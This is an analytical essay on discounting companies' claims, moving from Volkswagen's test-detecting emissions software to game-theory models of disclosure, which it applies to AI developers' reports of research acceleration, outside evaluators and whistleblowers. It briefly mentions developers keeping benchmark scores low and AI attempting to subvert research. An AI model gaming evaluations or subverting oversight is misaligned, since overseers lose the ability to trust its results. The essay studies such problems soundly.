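Volkswagen deceived a regulator about the harm its cars did, whereas Theranos misled investors and customers about what its product could do. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met the limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, only during official tests.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's engine software detected these tests from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, according to the EPA notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The steering wheel position helped identify a test because a car on rollers hardly ever turns. When the readings matched a test, the software switched the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it weakened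 them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

In some of the Volkswagen group's larger diesels, the software left the low-emission mode exactly one second after the initial phase of the test ended, according to an EPA notice reproduced by ScienceBlog.

Engineers at West Virginia University discovered the excess emissions by measuring them on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, had hired them to study diesel cars in the United States. They fitted portable instruments to two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove the cars in ordinary traffic. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, while the BMW generally met it. The engineers published their results in 2014.

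Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a repair that made little difference. Regulators kept testing the cars and questioning the company. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings intended only for tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reported that the software was in nearly half a million American cars and about 11 million worldwide.

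In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle claims over its smaller American diesels. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty and pay another $4.3 billion in penalties, according to the EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations*. The worldwide cost eventually passed €30 billion.

A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told all carmakers that it would add tests designed to find such software, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. Cheating is much harder when a company can't predict the test. A law that restricted AI developers according to their scores on a fixed set of benchmarks would have the same weakness as the old emissions test, because developers would know which scores to keep low.

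### Who had the evidence

| Case | What companies misreported | Who held the evidence | What broke the secrecy | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older antidepressants | How often trials succeeded and how well the drugs worked | The companies and the FDA | Researchers compared the FDA's files with the journals | About 20 years from the first approval |
| Theranos | What its own analyser could do | The company and its laboratory staff | Former employees spoke to a reporter | About two years from the first tests in pharmacies |
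| Volkswagen | Emissions in normal driving | The company, though anyone with a car and the right instruments could measure them | Independent engineers tested cars on the road | About seven years from the first sales |

The FDA had accurate results for the antidepressants, but for two decades doctors had an exaggerated view of how well the drugs worked. Confidential reports helped the FDA decide which drugs to approve but did little to inform people who read only the journals. California's required reports on internal AI models have the same limitation, because they go to the state and not to the public.

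Anyone could buy a Volkswagen and measure its exhaust, but outsiders can't measure the pace of a company's AI research that way, and no regulator has complete records of it. Of the three ways the truth came out in these cases, employees speaking up, as they did at Theranos, is the most likely to work for research acceleration.

### The trouble with famous frauds

Theranos and Volkswagen are famous because they did something extreme and the public found out, so they are poor evidence about how often companies mislead people. Suppose 1,000 companies make bold claims about secret technology and four become notorious for lying. Those four may have been the only liars, or there may have been 400, of whom 1% were caught. The famous cases would look the same either way. They also make exposure seem more certain than it is, because they can't include a fraud that nobody discovered.

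The antidepressant trials largely avoid this problem. Turner and colleagues included every trial of a certain kind that the FDA had reviewed for a group of approved drugs, whether or not anyone had accused the companies of misconduct, so they could count honest reports as well as misleading ones.

Misreporting in the drug trials was common but moderate. Each of the 12 older drugs had at least one trial that went unpublished or that a journal presented as positive when the FDA had not judged it so. Yet the drugs worked, and the typical exaggeration was about a third. Theranos, by contrast, overstated its revenue roughly a thousandfold. Someone who used Theranos as a guide to ordinary companies would expect too much fabrication and too little omission, and omission caused most of the distortion in the drug trials.

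Reporting bias may be worse for antidepressants than for the average drug. Similar comparisons for schizophrenia and anxiety drugs also found bias, but less of it. An antidepressant's advantage over a placebo is small, so many trials fail and companies have more failures to leave out.

The trials also provide little evidence about the concealment of good results. Only one of the 38 positive trials of older drugs went unpublished, because a drug company has a strong incentive to announce a success. AI developers have motives that the antidepressant makers lacked for hiding a success.

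## How far outsiders should discount what developers say

The antidepressant effects reported in medical journals were inflated by about a third, which researchers could calculate because the FDA had complete files. Nobody can calculate such a correction for AI developers' claims about research acceleration. Outsiders have to estimate one from what they know about the speaker, and they can use Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence.

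### What a boast is worth

Under Bayes' rule, a statement supports a claim only to the extent that the speaker is more likely to make it when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's rate of progress has doubled, and the company then says it has. The outsider expects 90% of companies whose rate had doubled to say so, but also 60% of the others. Out of 100 such companies, 27 of the 30 whose rate had doubled would say so, along with 42 of the other 70. Only 27 of those 69 statements would be true, so the outsider should raise the estimate from 30% to 39%.

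The table gives the same calculation for other behaviour, again with invented probabilities.

| What the company does | Chance if progress has doubled | Chance if it has not | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boasts of a doubling | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| Admits a doubling it would rather hide | 50% | 5% | 81% |
| Stays silent, though it usually boasts | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Stays silent, as it always does | 95% | 95% | 30% |

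Half of the companies with something to admit would keep quiet, but the admission is still strong evidence because hardly any company would make it falsely. Outsiders can learn something from the silence of a company that usually boasts, but nothing from the silence of one that would never discuss the subject.

Repeating a boast adds little evidence, because a company with a reason to boast once usually has the same reason to do it again. Three boasts would raise the estimate to 59% if each were independent evidence.

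### Cheap talk

The hard part is choosing the probabilities, and economists have studied what they should depend on. Cheap talk, meaning statements that anyone can make at no expense and nobody can check, can still be informative. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explains that a listener can completely believe a speaker who wants the same thing, but learns nothing from one whose interests are directly opposed.

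Most cases fall in between. Crawford and Sobel (1982) found in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's can credibly reveal only a range that contains the truth.

For example, a company's true speedup might lie anywhere from 1 to 3 with equal probability, and the company might want outsiders to believe a figure 0.2 higher than the truth. If outsiders believed exact figures, a company at 1.8 would claim 2. If they learned to subtract 0.2, it would claim 2.2, and so on, so no exact figure is credible. But the company can credibly say whether its speedup is above or below 1.6. Outsiders then assume the middle of the range it names, either 1.3 or 2.3. A company at exactly 1.6 wants them to believe 1.8, halfway between those two figures, so it gains nothing from lying. Companies further from the boundary do better by telling the truth.

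As the company's bias grows, the ranges it can credibly report get wider. With a bias of 0.02 it could credibly distinguish seven ranges, and with a bias of 0.5 or more it could not credibly say anything. A biased speaker may therefore be unable to communicate anything more precise than a vague statement. Anthropic's statement in August that AI had not yet doubled its pace is vague in this way, since it gives a range rather than a figure.

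Few real statements carry no penalty for lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, places cheap talk, which carries no such penalty, at one end of a scale and statements that cannot be false at the other. In his model, speakers who face a penalty for lying still exaggerate, but listeners expect this and can correct for much of it. Listeners learn more as the penalty rises. Investors can sue over a false statement in Anthropic's prospectus without proving intent, so a sentence there deserves a smaller discount than the same sentence in an essay.

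### When silence is bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently studied speakers who can withhold information but can't lie, for instance because they must show proof. Both concluded in 1981 that listeners should assume the worst about anyone who stays silent.

A simple game shows why. A sender sees a whole number from 1 to 5 and can either show it to a receiver or stay silent. The receiver guesses the number and earns more for an accurate guess, while the sender earns more for a high one. If every sender stayed silent, the receiver would guess the average, 3, so a sender with a 4 or a 5 would do better to show it. Once those senders do, the receiver can infer that a silent sender has a 1, 2 or 3, and will guess 2. A sender with a 3 will then show it too, which lowers the guess to 1.5, so a sender with a 2 will also show it. Only senders with a 1 have no reason to show their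 number.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play this game in a laboratory. Senders mostly showed high numbers and hid low ones, as the theory predicts. But many receivers were not suspicious enough when a sender hid a number, and guessed too high unless they repeatedly got feedback on their mistakes. Senders had a fairly accurate idea of what receivers would guess, and those who expected high guesses hid their numbers more often.

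People outside AI companies almost never learn what a silent company knew, so they rarely get feedback on whether they interpreted its silence correctly. A VoxEU column concludes that policymakers should help consumers interpret silence. For AI, a regulator could publish a list of companies that declined to answer a standard question.

Silence is also harder to interpret outside the laboratory. In 1983 Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure, such as the value of the information to competitors. In the example of speedups between 1 and 3, suppose a company wants to seem fast and can prove its figure, but publishing the proof would do as much harm as being thought 0.5 slower. It will publish only if its speedup is above 2, because silent companies then average 1.5 and a company at exactly 2 would gain 0.5 by publishing but also lose 0.5. Outsiders can't tell whether a silent company is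 at 1.1 or 1.9. If the harm were 1 or more, no company would publish, and outsiders would learn nothing from silence.

Ronald Dye identified another reason in 1985: listeners may not know whether the speaker has the information. Suppose half of all companies had never measured their speedup and couldn't prove that they hadn't. A company that had measured a low speedup could then stay silent and be mistaken for one of them, so silence should lower an outsider's estimate only from 2 to about 1.83. If nine companies in ten had measured their speedup, silence should lower it to about 1.48. A rule requiring every developer to measure its acceleration would therefore make silence more informative, even if the rule didn't require anyone to publish the result.

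With AI developers, outsiders face the further difficulty of working out what counts as bad news. A company would hide a low speedup if it wanted to impress investors and a high one if it wanted to avoid regulation, and it could want both at the same time.

### Talking to investors and regulators at once

Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons found in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that a second audience can make a speaker more honest. Suppose regulators will impose rules that cost a company 6 if they believe its progress has doubled, whether or not they are right. If progress really has doubled, investors' belief in it is worth 10 to the company, because it can deliver what they expect. If it hasn't, their belief is worth only 4, because they will soon be disappointed. The company therefore gains from convincing both audiences that its progress has doubled only if it really has.

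In this example, a company speaking privately would tell investors that it had doubled its progress and tell regulators that it had not, whichever was true. In public it has to tell both the same thing. If a company that has doubled its progress says so, it gains 10 from investors and loses 6 from regulators, a net gain of 4. A company that has not would gain only 4 from investors by making the same claim and still lose 6 from regulators, a net loss of 2. Both companies therefore tell the truth in public.

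Two opposed audiences produce this result only if the truth changes which one matters more to the company. If investors' belief in a doubling were worth the same to the company whatever the facts, the company would always claim a doubling when that value was 10 and always deny one when it was 5. Investors therefore help to keep companies honest mainly when they can soon find out whether better models have arrived.

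Farrell and Gibbons also found that a second audience can spoil communication. A developer that wanted help with security might privately tell a government agency about a dangerous advance, but refuse if competitors or investors could hear.

In *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets* (1988), Robert Gertner, Gibbons and David Scharfstein considered a firm whose financing terms give information to both investors and a competitor. Investors who price the firm fairly cannot be fooled on average, because strong firms lose about as much from being confused with weak ones as weak ones gain, so the competitor's response determines whether firms reveal their quality. If strong and weak firms are equally common and earn 10 and 6 from their products when the competitor can't tell them apart, they earn 8 on average. If revealing their quality made the competitor fight strong firms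 harder, so that each type earned 7, firms would do better on average by hiding it. If the competitor instead gave up when it saw a strong firm, the average could rise above 8 and firms would reveal their quality. This agrees with Gill's finding that a leader in a research race reveals its results when they deter its rival more than they help the rival.

Companies can also address each audience in a different document, report a different measure to each, or use wording that each can interpret as it prefers. In August, Anthropic said that AI had considerably sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. The first half of that statement could encourage investors, and the second could reassure regulators. Audiences with opposing interests do the most to keep a company accurate when they read the same precise sentence, as they do in a prospectus. Outsiders can create a weaker version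 of this effect by comparing a company's documents and publicising the differences.

### Five questions about a claim

These theories suggest that outsiders should ask whom the company is addressing and whether it gains or loses if that audience believes the claim. They should discount claims that serve the company's interest and give extra weight to claims that harm it. Many claims help the company with one audience and hurt it with another, so outsiders have to judge which audience the company cared about more at the time.

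Outsiders can also ask whether the company fixed the measure in advance, as drug companies must when they register a trial, or could pick the most flattering one afterwards.

Finally, an outsider should ask who can check the claim and what the company would lose by lying. A company is less likely to make a false claim when an employee could contradict it, an evaluator has access to records, or an investor could sue.

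The table applies these questions to a boast and a denial that Anthropic made ten weeks apart.

| Question | June: engineers merge 8 times as much code | August: AI has not yet doubled the pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| Who was the audience? | General readers, with a share offering ahead | Readers of a safety document, including officials |
| Which way did Anthropic gain? | By seeming fast | By seeming slow |
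| Had it fixed the measure in advance? | No | Partly: its policy set the threshold at 2 but left the baseline to judgement |
| Who could check? | Only people with access to its code records | METR, which could read the private version |
| What would a lie have cost? | A possible fraud case if it had invented the count | METR's trust, and perhaps a fine under California law |

An outsider should assess the boast's two claims separately. The count of code is probably accurate, since Anthropic had records, many employees could have contradicted it, and inventing a figure would have been a serious risk for a company about to sell shares. But the count is weak evidence that research has doubled in speed, because a company whose agents write most of its code would produce a figure like this with or without a doubling. If it would publish one 80% of the time after a doubling and 60% of the time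 without one, an outsider who had put the chance of a doubling at 30% should raise it only to 36%.

The figure is more useful for ruling things out. Kwa argues that code could not have risen eightfold if researchers' other work were a strict bottleneck. But the extra code may be worth little. A commenter on Kwa's analysis described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his model, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had.

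Outsiders should also discount Anthropic's August denial that its progress had doubled, because a developer may gain from understating its progress. Anthropic might have said "not yet" 95% of the time if its progress had not doubled, and 50% of the time if it had just doubled, since an estimate slightly below 2 would still have been easy to defend. The denial should then lower an outsider's estimate of the probability of a doubling from 30% to 18%. A denial from someone with nothing to gain, who would make it only 10% of the time after a doubling, would lower that estimate from 30% to about 4%.

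Anthropic also admitted in the same passage that AI had sped up its research considerably and that it was less confident than before. These admissions were against its interest in that document, so they deserved more weight than the denial. A careful reader in August could have concluded that the speedup was substantial and possibly close to 2, which is about what was in the private version, according to Brinsa.

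Anthropic's November statement that it had met its threshold was only partly an admission against interest, because investors might welcome the news. The statement deserved a good deal of weight mainly because of the legal liability and because METR had seen the records.

### Measures that companies could report

Outsiders would have to guess less if companies reported standard measures. Chan and colleagues propose 14 and, for most, consider how hard they are to collect and how sensitive companies would find them. The table lists five.

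| Measure | What it could reveal | Why a company might withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed test score | How fast training is becoming more efficient | It might show that the company is behind |
| Staff's own estimates of their productivity | Which tasks and teams AI helps most | Little reason; good results help recruiting |
| Trials of people alone, AI alone and both together | Whether people still improve the work | Either result could be awkward |
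| How researchers spend their time, recorded by software | Whether they have moved from doing research to directing AI | It could expose priorities and weaknesses |
| AI's part in major decisions, such as launching a training run | How much people have handed over | It reveals strategy |

The trials illustrate the problem of two audiences, because a company might have a reason to hide the result whatever it was. If people working with AI do much better than AI alone, the result could undermine the company's advertising for its agents. If AI alone does better, the result could alarm the public about unemployment or runaway progress.

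Companies are likely to volunteer benchmark scores and staff surveys, which are among the easiest measures to misread. Chan and colleagues expect companies with strong benchmark results to share them and those with weak results to leave them out. They also note that staff may overestimate the benefits of a new tool at first, then underestimate them as they get used to it. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's survey of 16 employees and recommended a larger sample, different wording and more answer options. These changes would make a survey more precise but would not stop people from misjudging their own productivity.

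Training efficiency is a better measure of progress and only moderately sensitive. But it doesn't identify the cause of an improvement, which could be better data or a larger training run. Companies also have to collect it consistently, which might require them to train additional models.

For the more sensitive measures, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps published only as industry totals. Candidates include AI's part in major decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, how companies divide their computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to computing. Totals protect secrets less well when few companies report, because each can subtract its own figure, and if only two report, each learns the other's exactly. An industry average could also hide one company pulling far ahead.

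Outside researchers can use public profiles and job advertisements to estimate some things for themselves, such as how many AI researchers a company employs. But headcount is ambiguous evidence of acceleration, because AI that replaces researchers would reduce it, while AI that makes each researcher more valuable could lead a company to hire more.

OpenAI's proposal for mandatory tracking would be much more useful if it adopted a fixed list like this one. Outsiders could see which items a company had left blank, and if the law required companies to collect the data, none could claim not to know. CSET supports collecting more indicators but warns that extreme scenarios, in which AI research suddenly takes off, may still be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

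### What evaluators may publish

An outside evaluator can report on evidence that a developer won't publish, but the terms of access affect what readers can conclude. METR worked under two sets of terms at Anthropic within a few months. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under terms that let Anthropic remove any passage or veto the whole review. For the assessment of research acceleration, Anthropic could remove only non-public information, and METR could tell readers that something had been removed.

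A company's veto over outside reviews mainly limits what readers can infer when no review appears. If evaluators are honest, a favourable review is still good evidence even when the company could have blocked it. But when there is no review, readers can't tell whether the company blocked one or nobody wrote one. Evaluators with the right to disclose redactions can remove this doubt by telling readers that the company withheld something. A veto can also affect published reviews if evaluators soften their criticism to get it past the company. Jurkovic and colleagues addressed this concern by stating that they made small changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not change any conclusion.

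The number of redactions is a poor guide to a company's openness. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it, and the review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. The assessment had better terms, yet Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from it. METR saw far more confidential material for the assessment, so there was more to remove.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it, and that details of computing and training can stay confidential. Anthropic named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators along with METR. Several evaluators are better than one because a company that dislikes a critical finding can't end scrutiny by dropping one of them. But if the company chooses all of them, they could all have reason to be cautious about criticising it.

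Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers need to trust only their honesty and not their scientific judgement. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one. She also thinks companies' claims about risk are mostly too vague to verify, and that investigators should focus on producing new evidence. Six weeks later, METR's assessment of research acceleration fell well short of her standard of transparency because the evidence belonged to Anthropic.

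As a compromise, redactions could expire. A training method worth hiding today may be common knowledge in a year, and evaluators could then publish the evidence behind their verdict. Outsiders would get it too late to act on that finding, but they could learn how far to trust the evaluator and the company next time. They now lack this kind of feedback, which made receivers in laboratory experiments more sceptical.

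### Whistleblowers and subpoenas

Employees know things that no evaluator has thought to ask about. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* calls for companies to publish their rules for models they use internally and to protect whistleblowers much better so that the public can be confident the companies follow those rules.

Protecting employees who speak up also makes their silence more informative. Suppose 50 employees know that a company has misrepresented its acceleration, and each independently has a 2% chance of speaking up. The chance that at least one does is about 64%. If better protection raised each person's chance to 5%, the chance of hearing from at least one would rise to about 92%, and outsiders could reasonably be somewhat reassured by silence.

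Employees don't decide independently of one another whether to criticise their company. They often own stock in it, share its leaders' opinion of it and watch what happens to the first person who complains. Until 2024, former OpenAI employees who criticised the company risked losing their vested equity under its exit agreements. OpenAI dropped those terms after Vox reported on them.

Existing whistleblower laws also cover overstatement better than concealment. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in larger cases, but only if the company broke securities law, for example by exaggerating to investors. California law protects reports of catastrophic danger. An employee who knows only that progress is faster than the company has admitted may not qualify under either. A new law could cover that employee by protecting anyone who tells a regulator that a company's public statements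 about acceleration contradict its own records.

The government can subpoena those records without waiting for an employee to come forward. The Federal Trade Commission has already demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic and has said it will send demands to more organisations, according to Curi. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. A congressional committee could study METR's redacted evidence in private and publish a conclusion, but it would need technical experts to interpret evidence that left METR's own team uncertain.

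Subpoenas that single out one company could make the others more secretive. Anthropic let METR inspect its research and is the only company whose executives the FTC has confirmed it wants to question. Curi writes that this appears to confirm Anthropic's warning to investors that it would face disproportionate scrutiny. The FTC is investigating consumer harm, not acceleration, but a competitor could still conclude that being open leads to investigation. Sending the same questions to every leading developer would avoid punishing the most open one.

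### The cost of disbelieving everyone

An outsider who dismisses everything developers say will never be misled by them, but will also miss a true warning. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 among its staff typically thought it had doubled their productivity. In *wunan's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, wunan quoted an argument that if the figures were right, progress would be ahead of even the most aggressive scenarios, and replied, "I basically just don't believe it". The post cited METR's finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them, which was a good reason for doubt.

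A year later, METR found that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled. The finding surprised many well-informed people, though it does not prove the sceptics wrong about Opus 4.5, because stronger models had arrived in the meantime. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks that people inside the companies had been warning openly that what they knew was alarming, and that anyone who had to change their mind a lot in November 2026 had discounted those warnings too heavily.

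A weakness of his argument is that people who were sincerely wrong, or who wanted to impress investors, might have given the same warnings. METR's first trial showed that sincere reports can be inaccurate. But Amodei's warning in September deserved more weight than a simple boast, because it came with a call for the industry to slow down, which could cost Anthropic money if governments or competitors took it seriously.

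Under Bayes' rule, an outsider's estimates after each thing a company might do must average to the original estimate, weighted by how likely each is. In the first example, 69% of companies boast and 31% stay silent. A boast raises the outsider's estimate from 30% to 39% and silence lowers it to 10%, so the weighted average is still 30%. Anyone who would lower their estimate after a boast must raise it after silence. Some critics break this rule by treating a company's boasts as hype, its denials as concealment and its silence as secrecy, and believing the opposite of whatever it says. Someone who would reach the same conclusion whatever the company did isn't using its behaviour as evidence.

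A discounted claim can also be strong enough to act on. If being caught unprepared for a doubling would cost a government three times as much as preparing for it, the government should prepare once the probability passes one third. A boast that raises its estimate from 30% to 39% should therefore change its decision, even though most such boasts are false.
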